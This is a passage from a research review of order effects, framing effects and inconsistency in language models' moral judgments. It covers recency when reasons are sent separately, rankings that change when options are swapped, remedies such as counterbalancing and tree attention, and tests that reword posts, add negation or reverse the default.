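The regression gives a rough idea of how many flips cancel out. A factor of 1.55, the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro with separate messages, can change the chance of a favorable recommendation by at most about 11 percentage points, a maximum reached only in evenly balanced dilemmas. But this model's verdicts flipped in 22.3 percent of cases, so roughly half or more of its flips must have cancelled out, with one toward the earlier reason for each one toward the later. Those flips could all be noise, or they could be real order effects that run in different directions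 in different dilemmas. One run per conversation is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

All four models leaned toward the later reason to a similar degree, which noise cannot explain. The judge is also an unlikely source, because its prompt contained the description, the proposed action and the reply, but not the rest of the conversation. The agreement between the models is more convincing than any one model's p-value, which may be too low. The regression allows dilemmas to differ in how favorable the advice is overall, but not in how much order affects it, so it treats repeated conversations about one dilemma as more independent than they are.

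### Why the later reason weighs more

Any explanation of the recency effect has to account for three results. The effect appears when the reasons come in separate messages, but hardly at all when they come in one. It appears in Claude, whose answers don't change with the user's stated view. It also persists on average when the user goes on to talk about the weather, so the later reason does not need to be the last thing the model reads.

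The obvious difference between the two formats is that the model replies between the reasons when they come in separate messages. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, describe a fault they call self-anchored drift, in which a model makes assumptions from partial information and still relies on them after receiving the rest. A small open model in their experiments solved 90 percent of math problems when it received each one whole, but 66 percent when the same information arrived over several messages. Replacing its earlier replies with neutral acknowledgments brought its predictions closer to those it made from the whole problem.

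By itself, though, this mechanism predicts a primacy effect, because a model that sticks to its first reply should favor the first reason. It would produce the observed recency effect only if the first reply weakened the reason it responded to. This sometimes happens. Claude told the resort guest that the vacation was a weak reason before it knew what was on the other side. But the later reason also gets a reply before the final question, so the first reply would have to weaken its reason more than the second reply weakens the later one.

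Other experiments confirm that a model's own replies affect what it does later, but not in a consistent direction. When Li and colleagues replaced all earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged," 51 percent of failed tasks succeeded and 15 percent of successful ones failed, though some of these changes would have happened in any rerun. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference to its influence. In *BayesBench*, which is closer to moral advice, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the facts of 100 Reddit posts, piece by piece, and asked whether the poster was in the wrong. The models judged posters more leniently after conversing with them than after reading the facts with only neutral acknowledgments in between. This leniency was strongest early on, when the models had seen mostly background. However, the conversation also reworded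 the poster's messages, so the models' own replies may not be the only cause.

Tennant and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the models may fail at state tracking, or keeping an up-to-date record of a changing situation. These models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that each update can push the record into a deeper layer, where shallower layers cannot read it, until the model runs out of layers.

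However, with two reasons the model has only two changes to track, and it can write the current balance in its reply and reread it later. A state-tracking failure should also appear when both reasons come in one message, since the model has just as many reasons to track. Models also don't seem to neglect the earlier message in such short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had models summarize documents that arrived over several turns. After two turns, 48 percent of the citations went to documents from the first turn and 49 percent to those from the second. After eight turns, the latest turn received 20 percent and the second and third received 8 percent. State tracking may therefore matter more in longer conversations than in the short ones that produced the recency effect.

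Deference to the user fits the contrast between the two formats better. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models a counterargument to their own answer to a factual question. In one condition the user raised it as a follow-up, and in the other the model compared both answers side by side. GPT-4.1 switched to the opposing answer 36 percent of the time after the follow-up and 27 percent in the comparison. For Llama 4 Maverick the figures were 65 and 41 percent. Of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini switched more often after the follow-up. A reason the user gives after the model's advice can look like an objection to that advice, even if the user only meant to add the remaining considerations.

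The results for Claude count against deference as the main cause. Changing the user's stated view from opposition to support had little effect on its verdicts, while reversing the order of arguments sent in separate messages multiplied its odds by almost 1.5. *Consistency Is Not Validity* also found that training made verdicts steadier under reordering but reduced sycophancy in none of its runs, so one fault can lessen without the other. Someone could reply that Claude resists open pressure and yields to subtler kinds, but then the stated-view test would not be measuring the relevant sort of deference.

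A model might also treat the later reason as a clue to what the user wants. Claude made this inference in the resort conversation. When the guest added that armed guards search everyone's luggage, Claude objected that "each round of this conversation has escalated constraints to justify inaction." But Claude resisted what it took to be the user's wish, so inferring a motive from the sequence doesn't necessarily make a model favor the later reason. The order effect also persisted on average when users had already stated their views, which left the model less need to guess. This evidence isn't decisive, because a user who states one view and then raises a reason against it may be having second thoughts.

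The best fit may be a simpler tendency to give new messages too much weight relative to the model's existing view. Kawada and Kellis measured this tendency in arithmetic, where models discounted their own earlier view when a message proposed an answer. The one-message version has no earlier view to discount, so the order of the reasons should matter little, as Tennant and colleagues found. The tendency also doesn't depend on pleasing anyone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that models follow false factual claims from other sources as well as from the user, and do so more often when the source seems reliable. It made little difference whether the models believed that the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

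People who adjust their opinion after each piece of evidence can show the same pattern. In Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, a reason against a claim removes a share of a person's current confidence, while a reason for it closes a share of the remaining distance to certainty. If both shares are one half and the person starts at 50 percent, a reason for and then a reason against move confidence to 75 and then 37.5 percent. The reverse order moves it to 25 and then 62.5 percent. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested this model on people and found recency when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the pieces of evidence were further apart in value, and remained significant after training meant to help. Whether language models follow such a rule in moral advice is an open question.

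Two changes to the experiment would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could keep the reasons in separate messages but replace the model's reply to the first with "Acknowledged." If recency disappeared, the cause would be the original reply or the view it commits the model to. If recency remained, the break between messages would be enough to cause it. Researchers could also have the user present the two reasons as other people's opinions, one from each person, and say that the order was chosen at random. This would remove most of what the order might reveal about the user's wishes.

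### What the experiment leaves open

The conversations had at most five turns and included only two original reasons, so they provide little evidence about longer deliberation or about a case with ten considerations. The scripted user also never responds to the model's replies. A real shopper who had just read a list of places to borrow supplies might not bring up her budget again.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models under test, and it also prepared the dilemmas, wrote the new facts and judged the replies. As the judge, it could treat its own family's advice differently from Claude's, so comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between two orders for one model. Gemini wrote each new fact to oppose the advice a model gave when the two reasons came in separate messages, with the reason in favor last. The researchers then reused that fact in the other versions. Because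 order changed some of the advice, the same fact could oppose the model's advice in one version and support it in another.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The nearest evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and it suggests that newer models still have the underlying problem. When Li and colleagues gave five models the instructions for a task in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, but its average score still fell by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 also followed credible sources far less often, even when they were right. Similarly, in the moral dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 was the model least influenced by the user's view and also by relevant new facts. A later model could therefore score better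 on order invariance simply because it changes its answers less, and a repeat of the experiment would need to include relevant new facts to detect this.

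## Swapping two options: unstable rankings and attempts to train the instability away

In a conversation, the effect of the order of reasons is hard to separate from the effects of the model's own replies and its guesses about what the user wants. A simpler test is to have a model choose between two options in one prompt, then swap their order and ask again. Wasson and colleagues did this with pairs of wrongs and checked whether a model's answers fit a ranking from worst to least bad. If a model chooses by weighing moral values, its choices should fit the same ranking regardless of which wrong the prompt lists first.

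### What a ranking requires

Suppose a model judges cheating at cards worse than breaking a curfew, and breaking a curfew worse than holding a bake sale for a rival team. Its judgments fit a ranking only if it also judges cheating worse than the bake sale, a requirement decision theorists call transitivity. If it instead judges the bake sale worse than cheating, its judgments form a cycle, and no ranking fits them.

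Because a model's choices are probabilistic, the researchers used three rules for deciding when a set of choices fits a ranking. The weak rule requires a single ranking of wrongs such that, in every pair, the model judges the higher-ranked one worse at least 50 percent of the time. The strict rule raises this to 90 percent. The third rule allows several rankings, as if the model drew one at random before each choice, which might suit a system that serves people with different values. This rule can reject a model that passes the weak one. If a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, every ranking it could draw puts x above z, so the third rule requires it to always judge x worse than z. The weak rule requires this only half the time.

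### Seven wrongs in both orders

The wrongs came from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgment to several separate concerns. Wasson and colleagues used seven: physical harm, emotional harm, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each wrong was a one-sentence story. There were six sets of seven stories, ranging from more to less severe, and each set made 21 pairs. Five models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) saw every pair in both orders and answered "1" or "2", which gives 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 choice sets of 21 choices each.

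Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a ranking under the weak rule, 8 under the strict rule and 13 under the rule that allows several rankings. GPT-5.2 produced six of the eight sets that met the strict rule. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a ranking only about once in 400 sets, so the choices were far more structured than chance.

However, much of this structure depended on the order of the stories. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping them changed the ranking, changed which cycles appeared, or determined whether there was a ranking at all. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because the researchers read the probabilities directly. But the test is demanding, since even if each of the 21 pairs had an independent 5 percent chance of changing sides, all of them would stay the same only 34 percent of the time. The individual rankings that Wasson and colleagues list show how much the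 changes varied in severity.

| What happened when the stories were swapped | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same ranking | 2 |
| Ranking changed in 1 to 3 of the 21 pairs | 7 |
| Ranking changed in 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs | 5 |
| Ranking in one order, cycles in the other | 8 |
| Different cycles in the two orders | 6 |
| Same cycle in both orders | 2 |

All the small changes came from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and both identical rankings came from GPT-5.2. The other three models produced the five near-complete reversals, including Grok's at the fourth severity level.

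| Rank | Original order | Stories swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Swerving to run over a squirrel | Canceling a blind date on seeing the woman |
| 2 | Eating pizza off a dead body in a morgue | Ignoring a curfew |
| 3 | Telling a girlfriend she must convert | Holding a bake sale for a husband's rival team |
| 4 | Cheating strangers at cards | Cheating strangers at cards |
| 5 | Ignoring a curfew | Telling a girlfriend she must convert |
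| 6 | Canceling a blind date on seeing the woman | Swerving to run over a squirrel |
| 7 | Holding a bake sale for a husband's rival team | Eating pizza off a dead body in a morgue |

Swapping the order can change a model's ranking even when people rate one option clearly worse. On a five-point scale of wrongness, people had rated running over the squirrel 3.2 and the bake sale 1.9, but Grok judged the bake sale worse in one of the two orders.

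For the ranking to reverse like this, Grok must have favored the same number in both orders for 18 of the 21 pairs. The content of the stories decided only the other three. Position bias can also produce a perfectly transitive ranking. If a researcher always listed the seven principles in the same sequence, a model that always answered "1" would appear to rank them in that sequence, and in the reverse sequence after the swap. So a model can pass the test for transitivity without weighing the principles, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge when they call it necessary but not sufficient.

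The strict rule doesn't prevent this either. Grok satisfied the rule once, at the most severe level, with the stories swapped. In that ranking, an ambassador's joke about the stupidity of Americans was at the top and a man who stops his wife from leaving home was at the bottom. With the stories in their original order, these two positions in the ranking were reversed.

A preference for the number "1" would look the same here as a preference for whatever comes first, because the researchers moved the stories and left the numbers in place. In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two in twelve older models by also swapping only the letters, or moving each letter together with its text. A model that always answers "B" looks perfectly consistent when each letter moves with its text, because it picks the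 same action both times, but completely inconsistent when only the letters are swapped. Llama 2 13B tended to answer "B" in ambiguous dilemmas, and its measured consistency differed by almost 80 percentage points between these two methods.

### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before describing its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six severity levels, the disorder mostly disappeared. Four of the five models now had a single ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study also put those two at the top and bottom.

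Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the twelve individual sets it came from. They write that the same is true of GPT-5.2, but in their table its averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave at the fourth severity level, in both orders. The agreement between models may also be partly due to the stories, since people rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts at every level.

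Averaging over order alone is easier to defend, on the view that it reveals a preference that position bias had hidden. Suppose the content of two stories gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent, that story A is worse than story B, and being listed first multiplies a story's odds by 4. The model then reports odds of 6 to 1 (86 percent) when A is listed first and 0.375 to 1 (27 percent) when B is. The average of the two percentages is 56 percent, which is correctly above 50. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root recovers 1.5 exactly.

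But any two answers can be split in this way into a part due to content and a part due to position, so the split is not evidence that the model has an underlying preference. It would be better evidence if the averaged preferences formed a ranking at each severity level, or predicted the model's choices between new stories about the same principles. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and severity levels together, so their result doesn't show how much of the artifact came from mixing orders and how much from mixing different stories. They have published the probabilities, so anyone could check by averaging over the two orders alone.

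### Does reasoning help?

All five models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more orderly. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from moral dilemmas, which is encouraging but limited. It asked models to choose between honesty and deception when honesty had a downside. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise. The models favored whichever option came last, but less strongly when they reasoned before choosing.

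However, reasoning also made the models more honest, and the gain was generally larger when the deceptive option came last. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models settling on the same default answer in both orders. In a dilemma between a squirrel and a corpse, a model may have no such default.

Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on other tasks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on economic choices. When the models explained their reasoning first, estimated position bias rose in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and changed direction in the fourth. In the older moral experiment by Zhou and colleagues, reasoning raised GPT-3.5's consistency on ambiguous dilemmas from 54 to 59 percent when the options were labeled A and B. When the options had no letters, consistency was 72 percent without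 reasoning and 71 percent with it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested the effect of removing explanations when models judge other models' answers. On hard comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became less stable without explanations, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

The results may be mixed partly because order affects the reasoning itself. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared machine learning research with a copy containing a deliberately planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92 percent of the time, so it was rarely just guessing. Whether it acted on the flaw depended on the order. Even when models were right in both orders, the order often changed how long they reasoned and how confident they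 were.

Longer reasoning also did not reliably reduce any of the six related biases that Kraishan (2026) measured in models from four families in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. These included framing and anchoring but not order effects. Having a model restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number) on all five test items, though five items are too few to be conclusive. According to *GYROval* (2026), a similarly simple instruction, telling a model that the options are in random order, does not remove order bias.

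Researchers could repeat the ranking experiment with reasoning. Yuan and colleagues let open models deliberate, then asked for a decision and read the probabilities of the two answers. Because each run produces different reasoning, researchers would need several runs for each pair in each order to separate the effect of the swap from noise.

### Rewarding a model for good arguments

If reasoning doesn't reliably remove the instability, training might. *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained Gemma 4 4B, a small open model, to argue well about moral dilemmas, on the theory that better arguments would lead to better judgments. The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that in each dilemma a character could fulfill either of two duties but not both.

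The training worked as a tournament. For each dilemma, the model received an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, and wrote eight arguments from that point of view. It then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Training then rewarded the kind of writing that won.

The researchers then tested the model on separate two-option dilemmas. On the ambiguous ones, the share of verdicts that flipped when the options were swapped fell from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. This was a side effect, since the tournament never rewarded the model for making the same choice in both orders.

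The other tests were less favorable. Moral sycophancy, measured as siding with the narrator of a conflict whichever party tells the story, barely changed, from 45.3 percent before training to 44.0 percent after. The share of replies that accepted the user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent when the model scored its own replies. A larger model put the levels above 50 percent but also found an increase. Accuracy fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent on picking the moral of a fable, the only test with a clear right answer.

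The paper's explanation is that the model learned to be decisive. It used "must" and "should" far more in its arguments, and "because" less. A model that reaches a verdict quickly can take its premises from the prompt, including the user's mistaken ones.

A model that becomes more decisive could also flip less often even if order influences it just as much. Suppose a model puts the odds of one option at 1.2 to 1, and the option's position doubles or halves them. The odds are then 2.4 to 1 in one order and 0.6 to 1 in the other, so the verdict flips. If training raises the starting odds to 5 to 1, the same position bias gives 10 to 1 and 2.5 to 1, and the verdict stays the same. The experiment counted verdicts, not probabilities, so it can't show whether this happened.

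One result does suggest that the sensitivity to order survived. When the trained model judged pairs of human-written arguments, its preference flipped in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training, even though it had become steadier when choosing between actions. These results come from one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Still, two variants of the method both made verdicts steadier without improving judgment.

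The researchers also gave the untrained model four worked examples in the prompt. Some targeted the faults the researchers wanted to correct, and others were random examples of the same kind of task.

| | Untrained | After training | Targeted examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
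| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Clear cases called irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 103 |

Targeted examples beat training on the first two measures and required almost no computing. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of replies, and it called 32 dilemmas irresolvable even though nearly everyone agrees on the answer. Even random examples cut flips by more than two thirds, but they made the other three measures in the table worse. A low flip rate is evidently easy to achieve, and optimizing for it alone could produce a worse adviser. In value extrapolation, a model trained to give one answer may also hide how uncertain the extrapolation is.

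### Running every order

Counterbalancing presents the options in different orders and combines the results, without changing the model. *GYROval* describes it as the only workable remedy for option-order bias when a user can see only a hosted model's text. Two options require two runs, and averaging each option's probability across them guarantees a result that doesn't depend on order. The number of runs needed to cover every order rises steeply with the number of options.

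| Items | Runs to cover every order | Runs to put each item in each position once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 7 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 |

The last column shows a common shortcut: rotating the list so that every item appears in every position. This balances positions but not neighbors, because each item follows the same item in nearly every ordering. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared rotation with other remedies on small, fast models that pick an answer from a list. The tasks were factual questions, sorting requests and web navigation, so the results only suggest what might work for moral questions.

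The paper's main measure was the gap between a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it got right in every order tested. Across seven datasets, the gap was 10.4 points for a model that saw each question once. Averaging over two random orders reduced it to 7.0 points, four orders to 5.0 and eight to 3.5, so each doubling of the number of orders removed about a third of the remaining gap. On questions with ten options, averaging over eight random orders left a smaller gap than averaging over all ten rotations.

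Comparing items two at a time keeps the number of runs from growing steeply as items are added. Wasson and colleagues needed 42 runs to compare seven wrongs in both orders, whereas testing every order of a single list of seven would have taken 5,040. However, pairwise choices can form cycles, which a single list cannot.

A simpler approach is to measure a model's preference for each position once and subtract it from every answer. When Liu and colleagues tried this, one correction left the gap unchanged and another raised it to 12.5 points. The corrections apparently failed because the effect of order differs from question to question, which makes a model's lean toward the first option in one dilemma a poor guide to its lean in the next.

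Averaging also works badly for written advice. If a model's advice to a shopper is to buy most of the goods when the options are in one order, and to leave most of them when the options are swapped, the average is "it depends," which matches neither answer. The shopper would learn more from seeing both answers.

### Abstaining when the orders disagree

Instead of averaging, a system can give a verdict only when both orders agree and otherwise decline to answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* tested this rule on models judging human-written arguments, using people's ratings as the standard. The untrained 4B model left 33.5 percent of pairs undecided, almost all because its preference flipped with the order. A 31B model from the same family left 10.7 percent undecided. On the pairs they decided, the two models were about equally accurate, at 78.5 and 80.4 percent.

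A verdict that stays the same when the options are swapped may therefore still be unreliable, because consistency rules out only errors caused by order. Where people had only a slight preference, the two models' consistent verdicts were right 55 and 57 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Where people's preference was strongest, they were right 93 and 95 percent of the time.

Abstaining loses little if the undecided cases are close calls anyway. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency often matter least for the final ranking. The 31B judge fits this description, since its preference flipped in 16.6 percent of the closest pairs and 2.6 percent of the clearest. The 4B judge still flipped in 22.7 percent of the clearest pairs, so its flips are much weaker evidence that a case is close. Moral dilemmas often lack an agreed standard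 for checking whether flips occur mainly in close cases. Without that check, a system that treats every flip as a sign of a hard question would rate clearly different acts, such as running over a squirrel and holding a bake sale, as about equally wrong.

Abstaining whenever reordering changes the answer loses more correct answers on longer lists, because the answer has to stay the same across more rearrangements. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's Decisions API, a service that picks from a list of options, and counted only the questions it got right in every order they tried. Its score on this measure was 97.8 percent of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2 percent with 151.

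### Building invariance into the model

The most direct training method shows a model the same examples with the options shuffled. Liu and colleagues found that this reduced the gap by less than one point. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets also fell, probably because the model had seen each question several times. Success on shuffled examples shows only that the model answers consistently on questions like the ones it trained on.

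Changing how the model processes the options gives a stronger guarantee. In the best-performing method, which Liu and colleagues call tree attention, the model processes each option as a separate branch after the question, without access to the other options or their positions in the list. A final step then compares the branches. Reordering the options cannot change the answer because the model's internal state doesn't record their order. The gap fell to zero with a single run per question, and a model trained this way was as accurate on average as the ordinary one.

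Even a guarantee of this kind doesn't ensure good answers. Another design, which processed the options without using the question, was just as invariant but 7.4 points less accurate. It did especially badly on questions that asked which option was *not* true, getting 44 percent right, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

Tree attention could work for comparing two wrongs or several courses of action. It is less suited to weighing considerations, because one may answer or cancel another, and a model that processes them on separate branches can account for this only in the final step. Tree attention alone would also not remove the recency effect when reasons arrive in separate messages, because the model replies to the first reason before it receives the second.

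## The same dilemma reworded: point of view, negation and default

Running a question in every order removes the effect of order, but the answer can still depend on the wording, which is harder to balance out. Two reasons have only two possible orders, but people can phrase a dilemma in any number of ways, so researchers have to pick a few rewordings and argue that each one leaves the facts unchanged. That is easy to argue when only a label changes, but much harder when the narrator changes.

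### Rewriting real conflicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the rewritten posts, giving 129,156 verdicts. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or that more information was needed. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the one the same model gave most often in three runs on the original post.

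There are three kinds of rewrites. Surface edits remove a minor sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant remark. Point-of-view edits retell the story in the first or third person, without Reddit vocabulary. Persuasion cues add a sentence that makes the narrator look better or worse.

| Change | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Adding that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
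| Persuasion cue | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling | "AITA for saying…" becomes "Am I at fault for saying…" | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

In one post, the narrator's ex had given them an old gaming chair "cuz I needed one" and, after the breakup, "said keep the chair." In the third-person version, "the main person" got the chair from "their partner," who told them to keep it. At least three of the four models changed their verdict. The breakup doesn't appear in the printed excerpt of the third-person version. If it is also missing from the full version, the rewrite lost a fact that could matter in a dispute over the chair. Two reviewers who checked 100 rewrites agreed that all kept the core conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

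Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the flips that followed surface edits as noise, because the models' verdicts on the original posts also varied between runs. On average, three identical runs failed to agree on 8.3 percent of posts. That figure is too high a baseline, because a single new run would differ from the majority only about a third to two thirds as often, or roughly 3 to 6 percent of the time. Surface edits therefore probably have a small real effect. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, whose verdicts flipped in 7.3 percent of cases although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9 percent of posts.

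The point-of-view flips are too frequent to be noise. The paper reports that 37.9 percent of dilemmas withstand the surface edits but flip when the point of view changes. This probably means that no surface edit changed any model's verdict, while at least one retelling changed at least one model's. Each dilemma then has eight chances to flip, since four models each judge two retellings, so the 37.9 percent measures how widespread the problem is, not how often a given model changes its verdict. Many of the flips were also mild, such as a move from blaming only the narrator to blaming both parties. About 55 percent of the point-of-view flips changed whether the narrator was at fault at all, or roughly 13 percent of the verdicts on retold posts.

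It is less clear that point of view is the cause. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person retelling changed the vocabulary but kept the point of view, and it still flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. The third-person retelling flipped only six percentage points more. Both retellings also came with different instructions. For an original post, the model chose among the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole," while for a third-person retelling it chose among labels such as "Main_At_Fault." A model might well be less likely to call someone an asshole than to say they were at fault. Giving every version the same neutral labels would show how much of the effect comes from the story rather than the labels.

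Persuasion cues sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. One narrator had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea and ended his post by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him. Across all posts, adding a self-justifying sentence raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a bias toward the user would have lowered it.

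### Changing the instructions and the format

Verdicts also changed when only the instructions differed. Having the models explain themselves before giving a verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set a model's behavior, changed 22.5 percent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than any rewording of the story. However, they tested these changes on a sample in which GPT-4.1's verdicts were spread evenly over the four ways of assigning blame. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable. The sample therefore had a larger share of unstable cases, so its flip rates can't be compared with those in the table.

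Without any instructions, the models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2 percent of replies, down from 38.2 percent, and gave no verdict in 21 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because a model sorted these replies into categories, and it agreed with one human rater only 48 percent of the time and with another only 56 percent. Still, someone who just tells a chatbot their story may get a kinder answer than a test with fixed labels would suggest.

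Even minor formatting changes can alter answers, at least in older models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, where the model chooses who dies. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53 percent of Llama 2 7B's answers and 20 percent of those of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and newer model. For the larger model, two new separators and an added question mark each changed about 11 percent. Such similar results from three unrelated edits suggest a common level of random variation, which the new labels clearly exceeded. The paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the same prompt was rerun, so that level is unconfirmed.

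Oh and Demberg also found that the options were unevenly ordered in an earlier experiment with these dilemmas. In about three quarters of the dilemmas between people and pets, choosing "Case 1" meant saving the pets, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to value pets over people.

### "Should" and "should not"

Negation is a stricter test because some pairs of answers contradict each other. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, running each phrasing 30 times. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate run, with "He should not rob the store."

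It is contradictory to agree with both statements but not to disagree with both, since someone might think that robbing the store is permissible but not required. A consistent judge's two agreement rates can therefore add up to less than 100 percent, but never more. The table shows these sums, calculated from the rates Elkins and Chun report.

| | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
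|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models, all dilemmas | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models, all dilemmas | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models, all dilemmas | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| US commercial models, robbery | 40% | 2% | 42% |
| US and Chinese models, medical dilemmas | 41% | 93% | 134% |

The medical dilemmas give the clearest evidence of contradiction, though there were only two of them. However one pairs the answers, both statements are accepted in at least a third of the pairs. The robbery dilemma shows how averages can hide the problem. The US models look almost consistent over all 14 dilemmas, with a sum of 91 percent, but only because they rejected both statements too often in some dilemmas and accepted both too often in others.

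Sums far below 100 percent could mean that the models found the actions permissible but not required. To check, Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 responses, and only one response took that position. The readers also found that, of 102 responses the agree-or-disagree scoring had counted as support for the action, 39 did not support it, and 25 of those argued against it. For example, a model might reject "He should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. The required format made such contradictions easier by putting the answer before the reasoning.

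The readers found real support for the actions in 34 percent of answers after "should" and 26 percent after "should not." This 8-point gap is much smaller than the 53-point gap in the small open models' raw answers. The inconsistency thus seems to come more from failures to express a moral view than from changes in the view itself. It can still mislead a user who reads only the first line, or distort a model of someone's values built from thousands of such answers.

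Reasoning before answering may make a model's answers more consistent. Across all the phrasings tested, including some more complicated ones, support for the action varied by 47 percentage points in the version of Grok 4.1 without reasoning and by 20 in the version with it. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and reasoning made little difference in the Reddit experiment, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under three sets of instructions 69 percent of the time with extended reasoning and 68 percent without it.

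### Reversing the default

Two versions of a dilemma can also differ in what happens if nobody acts. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 dilemmas in pairs that differ in this way. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it, and a friend knows how to euthanize it. The first version asks whether the driver should have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. A driver who favors euthanizing the deer should answer yes and then no, and one who opposes it should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times means that the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, a preference for doing nothing whatever the result.

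The rate of omission bias in the eight main models ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini's low figure is misleading because it answered yes both times in another 22.7 percent of cases. In further tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed omission bias in 17.9 percent of cases and Grok 4.3 in 11.9 percent. These dilemmas were unusually hard. The researchers had a model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of philosopher, and kept only dilemmas in which at least two of them consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged 30 percent on this set, compared with about 17 percent on a random sample of all the dilemmas they had prepared.

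Lee and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt.

| Instruction | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, then argue the opposite | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, then imagine the default reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

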